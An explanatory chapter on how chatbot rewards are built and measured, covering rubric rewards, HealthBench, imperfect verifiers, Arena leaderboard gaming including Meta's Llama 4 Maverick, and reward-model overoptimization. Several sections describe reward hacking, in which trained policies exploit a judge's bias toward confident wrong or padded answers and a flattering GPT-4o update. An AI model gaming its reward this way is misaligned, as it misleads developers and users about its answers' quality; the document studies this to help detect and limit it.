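For example, suppose a man who takes ibuprofen for a sore knee writes that a pharmacy measured his blood pressure at 144/92, which is mildly high. He asks whether he needs tablets for it. The weights in the table are from Gunjal and colleagues, but the criteria and answers are invented.

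| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises measuring again at home over several days | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care, such as chest pain | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Suggests changes such as less salt and more exercise | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Explains what the two numbers mean | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids recommending prescription drugs without a doctor | 0.9 | yes | no |
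| Reward | | 2.6/3.9 = 0.67 | 3.0/3.9 = 0.77 |

Answer A is short and sensible. Answer B is more thorough, but suggests that he try his wife's blood pressure tablets for a week. B still gets the higher reward, so training pushes the policy toward it. A would score higher only if the last criterion had a weight above 1.3. The developer could also give zero to any answer that fails that criterion, but somebody has to decide which mistakes are that serious.

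Answer C meets all five criteria and gets a reward of 1. It is 2,000 words long, lists forty symptoms, and puts the advice about measuring again somewhere in the middle. It never mentions the ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure and may explain the reading.

### What a checklist adds to a grade

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested rubric rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with rubrics written by OpenAI models. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. Compared with plain grades from 1 to 10 by the same judge, rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and accuracy by up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. Both percentages are relative increases.

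In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to set the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

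Much of the gain came from showing the judge a reference answer, which added 7.8 points. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer alone, but the difference was only 0.3 points. The models' rubrics did about as well as the doctors', so a developer with good reference answers may not need doctors to write every rubric.

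HealthBench favors training with rubrics because it also marks answers with rubrics. GPT-4o mini did the marking in both training and testing, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The science exam doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was smaller.

The weights mattered little. Removing the labels "essential", "important" and so on raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In the method that worked best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10, without adding up weights. This is less transparent, because nobody can see how much each criterion contributed to the grade.

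### Doctors' checklists

OpenAI launched HealthBench in May 2025. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric. According to TechRound, the rubrics have 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. GPT-4.1 marked the responses against these criteria.

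When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it claimed that its models already wrote better responses than experts, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). But a checklist can undervalue a doctor who tells a patient the one thing he needs to know in three sentences, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI now corrects for this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) by lowering the HealthBench score by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and raising it at the same rate for shorter answers. The table shows the figures after a correction on September 22, 2026.

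| Model | Score before adjustment | Average length in characters | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Without the adjustment, Terra would come first of the three, ahead of the more capable Astra.

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly at first. In a chart OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models in 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.0, o1 41.8 and o3 59.8. Astra's unadjusted score of 56.9 is lower than o3's, but the marking may have changed, and newer models may write shorter answers. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models. If so, the remaining differences in scores are a poor guide to quality.

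Some of the noise may come from the doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined why doctors disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. It attributed 81.8% of the variance to the individual case, and only small shares to the criterion or the doctor. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Filling these gaps might reduce disagreement a little, but they explained only about 3% of the variance.

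OpenAI recommends the newer HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical writing and research. Improvements on it have better predicted improvements on OpenAI's other tests. Astra scores 64.7 after adjustment for length, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 60.9 for the best Claude model, Fable 5. OpenAI designed this test, ran all the models and used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge, so a lead of a few points over a competitor needs independent confirmation.

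### Broad principles or a list for each prompt

A developer can also write one set of principles for all prompts and let a model apply them. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, called a "constitution". A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and those comparisons train a reward model. Developers still use written principles. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI says it taught GPT-6 Astra its Model Spec through many examples of how the principles apply in real situations.

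A principle such as "be honest about uncertainty" applies to both the letter and the blood pressure question, but the judge has to work out what it means in each case. A separate list of criteria for each prompt leaves the judge less to interpret but takes more work to write. Gunjal and colleagues' 20,166 medical questions needed about 155,000 criteria.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Open Rubric System*. Their system, OpenRS, starts from general principles that anyone can edit. A language model looks for the main differences between two answers and uses the principles to write weighted criteria for that pair. It then scores the first answer from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better) on each criterion. Suppose the short letter gets 2 on taking responsibility, with a weight of 3, and −1 on warmth, with a weight of 2. Its overall score is (3 × 2 − 2 × 1)/5 = 0.8.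 A program adds or subtracts points for anything it can check, such as length.

The researchers improved the general principles by automatic search, keeping edits that made the judge match people's choices more often on about 2,000 pairs. For particular domains, experts reviewed the judge's mistakes and approved changes. The improved principles raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%, with the same judge and instructions.

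They then trained one of Alibaba's models with either OpenRS or an ordinary learned reward model, keeping everything else the same. The OpenRS model averaged 71.3 across five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for the other. About 70% of that gain came from JudgeMark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the OpenRS model scored one point lower. These results give good reason to use OpenRS for judging, but are weaker evidence that it produces better letters.

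### Stories without human votes

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about writing. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, to write short fiction without human preference data or a stronger model as judge. Their method assumes that recognizing a better story is easier than writing one. To test this, they had the model choose the best of several of its own stories. More than half the time, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to ones the model had written in a single attempt.

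During training, the policy wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair on one criterion, such as plot. A story's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a criterion, gave it half the total weight, and divided the rest among the older ones. They chose 100 steps because longer training on a single criterion made the stories worse overall.

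Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than another model's verdict, but the annotators didn't compare the method with an ordinary fixed rubric. Only LLM judges did. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the new method beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the fixed rubric. The difference was smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge on another set of prompts, at 59.2% against 51.7%.

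Motwani and colleagues also trained the model on HealthBench, using the same 13 general criteria for every prompt. They report these improvements over the original model:

| Reward | All of HealthBench | Criteria that several doctors had confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, all criteria at once | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| A rubric for each prompt | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| 13 criteria, added one at a time | +14.6% | +25.4% |

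Gunjal and colleagues had found that a generic list worked worse than lists written for each prompt. Their generic list contained items such as "response is concise", while Motwani and colleagues' criteria were specific to health, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. A single list for a whole domain may therefore be enough if it is specific and introduced gradually during training. However, Motwani and colleagues built their 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which probably helped on HealthBench. The method needed no human votes, but it used doctors' knowledge of what a good answer contains.

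### Who checks the list

A skeptic could object that rubrics only move the measurement problem to writing the criteria. Answer C got full marks because the criteria left out ibuprofen, and a reward of 1 doesn't reveal the omission. The objection is even stronger for the letter. A model could write criteria for apologies in general, but only the woman knows whether her brother would take an explanation as an excuse.

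The objection is correct, but people can read and change a list, unlike a learned reward model. A doctor who sees Answer C can add a sixth criterion about ibuprofen with a weight of 1.0, and C's reward falls to 3.9/4.9, or 0.80. With a reward model, the developer would have to collect new comparisons and hope that training on them fixed the mistake. People can also argue about a written weight, for example if a doctor thinks that recommending someone else's tablets should carry a penalty greater than 0.9.

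Someone still has to read the questions and rubrics. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample science questions is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric lists an explanation of immulcifiers as an important criterion, so a chatbot that points out that they don't exist could score lower than one that explains them as if they did.

Anyone reading that rubric could spot the problem, but the two data sets contain about 305,000 criteria. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 850 hours, roughly a twentieth of the time people would need to score a million answers themselves. The same lists can then be used to score any number of answers. Spotting what a list leaves out takes longer, because the reader has to think of the missing criterion herself, as with the ibuprofen.

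### How much error training can tolerate

Tests and LLM judges, which researchers call verifiers when they supply the reward, both make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* examines whether these mistakes merely slow training down or can make the model worse. The answer depends on

J = (share of right answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

If J is positive, right answers earn more on average, so training makes them more common. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more and come to dominate. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. J is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a right answer's average advantage is half what it would be with a perfect verifier. The model still improves, but more slowly. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

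*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of error and several families of models, and its results also suggest that errors mainly affect how fast a model learns, as long as the verdicts are informative. It cautions that Qwen models can improve at math even when the rewards are wrong. Success with a poor verifier may therefore partly reflect what a model could already do.

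Random and systematic errors differ in this respect. A single value of J averages over all wrong answers, but an LLM judge may be much more likely to pass some than others. Suppose a judge passes 80% of right answers, 10% of hesitant wrong answers and 95% of confident wrong ones. At the start of training, half of the policy's answers are right, 45% are hesitant and wrong, and 5% are confident and wrong. The judge passes 18.5% of the wrong answers overall, so J is 0.8 − 0.185 = 0.615, which looks safe.

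The table shows the best policy when each answer's reward is its chance of passing, under the drift penalty used with learned reward models. A smaller β lets the policy change more. The last column assumes the judge passes wrong answers at random, at the same 18.5% rate.

| Drift penalty β | Answers that pass, if the judge favors confidence | Right answers, if the judge favors confidence | Right answers, if errors are random |
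|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 69% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 33% | over 99.9% |

If the judge's errors are random, more training keeps raising the share of right answers. If the judge favors confident answers, that share first rises and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. Confident wrong answers were rare at the start, so they hardly affected J, but they were the most likely to pass the judge.

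*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* warns that the errors of model-based verifiers are neither uniform nor independent, because judges are sensitive to details such as the order of answers and the wording of instructions. The reassuring results therefore apply better to random mistakes in labels than to an LLM judge grading answers against a rubric.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer generally can't identify the wrong answers that pass using only what they observe during this kind of training. They propose auditing some answers, using additional feedback about whether they are correct, and adjusting the training accordingly. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing only some of the answers reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers. The correction has to be strong enough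 to outweigh the verifier's push toward the errors. For the blood pressure question, doctors could audit the answers, and they would learn most from those that had received full marks.

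## What happens when a score becomes the target

A judge that favors confident answers does little harm while the chatbot rarely gives confident wrong answers, but it does much more harm once training has made such answers common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," dates from the 1990s.

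There are two ways for this to happen. A score can be split into three parts:

score = quality + luck + bias.

A chatbot's score reflects its quality, but also luck and bias. Luck is whatever would change if someone measured again, such as the effect of which visitors happened to vote on Arena. Bias is error that stays the same each time. If voters like long answers, for example, a padded answer has an advantage in every vote. A developer who picks the chatbot with the highest score tends to get more quality, more luck and more bias. Collecting new votes on that chatbot exposes the luck but doesn't remove the bias.

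Luck makes a winner look better than it is, but it doesn't make the winner a bad choice. If 27 models are equally good, the one with the luckiest votes is as good as any other. Bias in the scoring is more dangerous because the answers it favors most can be worse than average.

### The best of 27

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants of a model on Arena and publishes only the highest score. If the random errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the published score will be too high by 2.0 standard errors on average. The median is slightly lower, at 1.95. To find it, take the chance that one error stays below a given level, raise it to the 27th power to get the chance that all 27 do, and solve for the level where this equals one half.

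After 1,000 decisive votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the published score would be about 22 points too high. On Arena's overall board in November 2026, 20 points separated first place from fifth. With 3,000 votes per variant, the published score would be about 13 points too high.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of 27 will score about 31 points above the average variant. About half of that lead will be real and half luck. Testing many variants therefore finds a better model but overstates the improvement.

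### Private tests on Arena

Large developers tested many variants on Arena before publishing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied 2 million votes, cast up to April 2025, on 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's image leaderboard. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they no longer name Meta but add that the developer with 27 variants released a model that took second place.

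Eight of the thirteen authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The others are at universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say they began the study after noticing how rarely Arena showed visitors one of Cohere's models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck matters by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company with 27 attempts can exploit such noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so part of that difference was probably real.

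Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures conflict. In one part of the paper, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Such results depend mainly on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points that luck alone would add by the calculation above.

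LMArena also points out that the excess disappears as new votes come in. If a score based on 1,000 votes is 22 points too high, adding 2,000 new ones reduces the excess to about 7 points. The advantage from luck is therefore modest and temporary, though a company can announce its rank before the excess disappears.

### Who gets the data

Arena's prompts and votes are useful for training, so developers also gain from having their models shown often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licenses received 8.9%.

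LMArena objected that open models had 40.9%, and that the figure of about 9% left out models such as Meta's Llama. The two sides nearly agree on the total, since 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%.

The shares are unequal partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The scoring formula can correct ratings for how often a model appears, but the favored developers still get more data.

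Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts, but the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models, the final order was different when one model was retired just before the mix of tasks changed. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement distorted Arena's.

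Singh and colleagues report a gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with different amounts of this data, then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged the comparisons.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on the MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|
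| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers can fit their models to Arena without making them better in general. LMArena fairly objects that nobody voted in this experiment. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence about general ability, because a model can become better at open-ended requests without knowing more exam answers. The experiment shows that training on Arena's prompts helps on similar prompts, at least when GPT-4o judges the answers, but not whether people outside Arena would like the answers more.

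Practice is especially useful if the same questions come up again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a better example of bias than of luck. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that this score put Maverick in second place. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena was not the one people could download.

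Arena said on April 8 that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the downloadable version to its site.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by April 12. It cautions that gaps between scores are often marginal, so a difference of thirty places can be smaller than it sounds. More votes would not have solved the problem, because the higher rank belonged to a different model, the customized version. Visitors may have preferred that version's answers, but their votes can't show whether the answers were also more useful.

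### Arena's new rules and its customers

In its first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this didn't address the main complaint, which was that a developer could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score, and keep the other scores private. He wanted a footnote for the leading model stating how many variants its developer had tested and how they scored.

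Arena has since changed several rules. In its September 2025 rules, LMArena promised to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the model after its release. To address the Maverick problem, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, from April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score published at an early release on Arena to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test again.

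The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules of October 2026, as given in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers may withdraw unreleased models, and results stay private |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, as capacity permits |
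| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose the contests that reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from contests |

Arena now deals with luck reasonably well by collecting fresh votes, but developers can still use private tests to find out what voters like. Arena defends the tests because they let the public influence which variants go forward. This is a good argument only if voters choose the more useful model over one that is confidently wrong.

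Arena also has a financial interest in good relations with developers. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. When it announced new funding in January 2026, it reported sales at an annual rate of over $30 million and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with (LMArena, 2026). Investors valued it at $1.7 billion.

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies that issue bonds pay them for the ratings. There is no evidence that paying Arena improves a model's rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work, but not the private tests.

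### Measuring the rise and fall

Bias is harder to study than luck because someone has to know the true quality of the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a model instead. They treated the output of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward and called it the gold reward.

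The gold model chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm in the drift penalty. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

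best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them. Each method has its own values of α and β. The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this gives

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, it gives

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = βd.

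Optimizing too far can erase the gain entirely. This happens at twice the best distance for best-of-n sampling and at 2.7 times the best distance for reinforcement learning. The table shows the best-of-n formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers the proxy chooses from | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
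| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of their later experiment with 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

Luck can't explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls.

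Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy writes answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. In other experiments, they saw policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but having fewer than about 2,000 was almost useless. Surprisingly, quality peaked at nearly the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

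### What later work adds

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also get worse in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of policy, and size may matter more for these direct methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. Larger reward models also held up better in the older results, so the two findings agree if the policy also acts as its own reward model.

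Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p describes how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The gain rises at first with the square root of K, as Gao and colleagues had found, until a shortage of data limits it.

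Choosing the best of 27 answers gives a KL divergence of 2.33. At that value, the first part of the bound allows a gain of up to 2.16σ. The exact gain with a perfect judge is 2.0σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 Arena prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The rule implies that the possible gain increases very slowly with more comparisons. Raising pM from 1,000 to 1 million nearly doubles the largest KL worth allowing, but raises the limit on the gain by only 38%.

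The new study is much closer to current practice than one based on GPT-3, but its true reward is again a model's output. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments do not capture any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that their formulas may fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

### Countermeasures

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

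Stopping early works well if the developer knows where the peak is. Researchers with a gold model can see it. A developer without one can use Aouad and colleagues' rule to decide how much further to go with more data, but the rule doesn't give the exact stopping point, partly because nobody knows p for a real chatbot.

Using several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose three of them give an ordinary letter scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a strange one 2.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The strange letter has the higher average, but using each letter's lowest score as the reward favors the ordinary one, 0.9 to 0.5.

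But if all three models have learned from the same raters to reward padding, each can give a padded letter a high score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends such groups of models as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. However, according to a study cited in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

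Fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest answers can correct mistakes that the old data didn't reveal. Gao and colleagues adapted their formula to a policy that covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

A derivation by Gao and colleagues, taken literally, implies that four rounds of retraining on new feedback could reach four times the peak gain of one round, because each round would repeat the first round's gain. They relied on simplifying assumptions and did not test the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining slows over-optimization, but that the gains shrink from round to round. Retraining also can't remove the raters' own biases.

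### Checking a cheap reward with an expensive one

In these experiments, researchers could see quality fall because they had the gold reward. A developer training a real chatbot sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising. To detect the fall, the developer would need a better measure than the proxy, but if one had been available, they would have trained on it instead.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of pairs doesn't solve this, because the pairs may contain none of the unusual answers that the policy has learned to write. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several evaluations that treat accuracy on such pairs and the quality of the trained policy as separate questions. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had a different problem. They failed because they measured the approval that training had rewarded.

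A good reply to the circularity argument is that the second measure has to be better but can take more time per judgment, because a check needs far fewer judgments than training does. For example, doctors could compare a medical chatbot's latest answers with those of an earlier version. If the latest version wins only 45% of the time, about 1,050 decisive comparisons are enough to detect the decline reliably. At ten minutes each, they would take 175 hours, about 1% of the time people would need to score a million answers at a minute each.

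The doctors don't have to be very accurate, provided that their mistakes are random. If they pick the worse answer 30% of the time, a true win rate of 45% looks like 48%, and the check takes about 6,600 comparisons. It matters more that they don't share the bias that training has exploited. If that bias is a preference for long answers, a hasty doctor who doesn't have it is more useful here than a careful one who does.

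Checking a random sample of answers works best for detecting declines in quality that affect many answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none. The developer can improve its chance of finding one by checking more of the answers with the highest rewards and more conversations with vulnerable users, but this requires some idea of where dangerous answers are likely to appear.

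The check can also become a target. Suppose a developer saves 27 versions during training and releases the one that doctors rate best. Even if all 27 are equally good, the winner's result will be about 3 percentage points too high with 1,050 comparisons for each version. Testing it on new prompts with a second group of doctors can correct for that luck. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until doctors approve, the chatbot may learn flaws that doctors tend to overlook. Randomized trials with users would be harder to game, but they are too slow and expensive to run on every version.

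There is no expert to hire for the letter to the brother. A family therapist can judge whether a draft sounds sincere, but has never met the brother and may favor the same warm phrases that the reward model scores highly. The best remaining check is to ask a sample of users months later how their letters turned out, even though this is slow and some won't reply.
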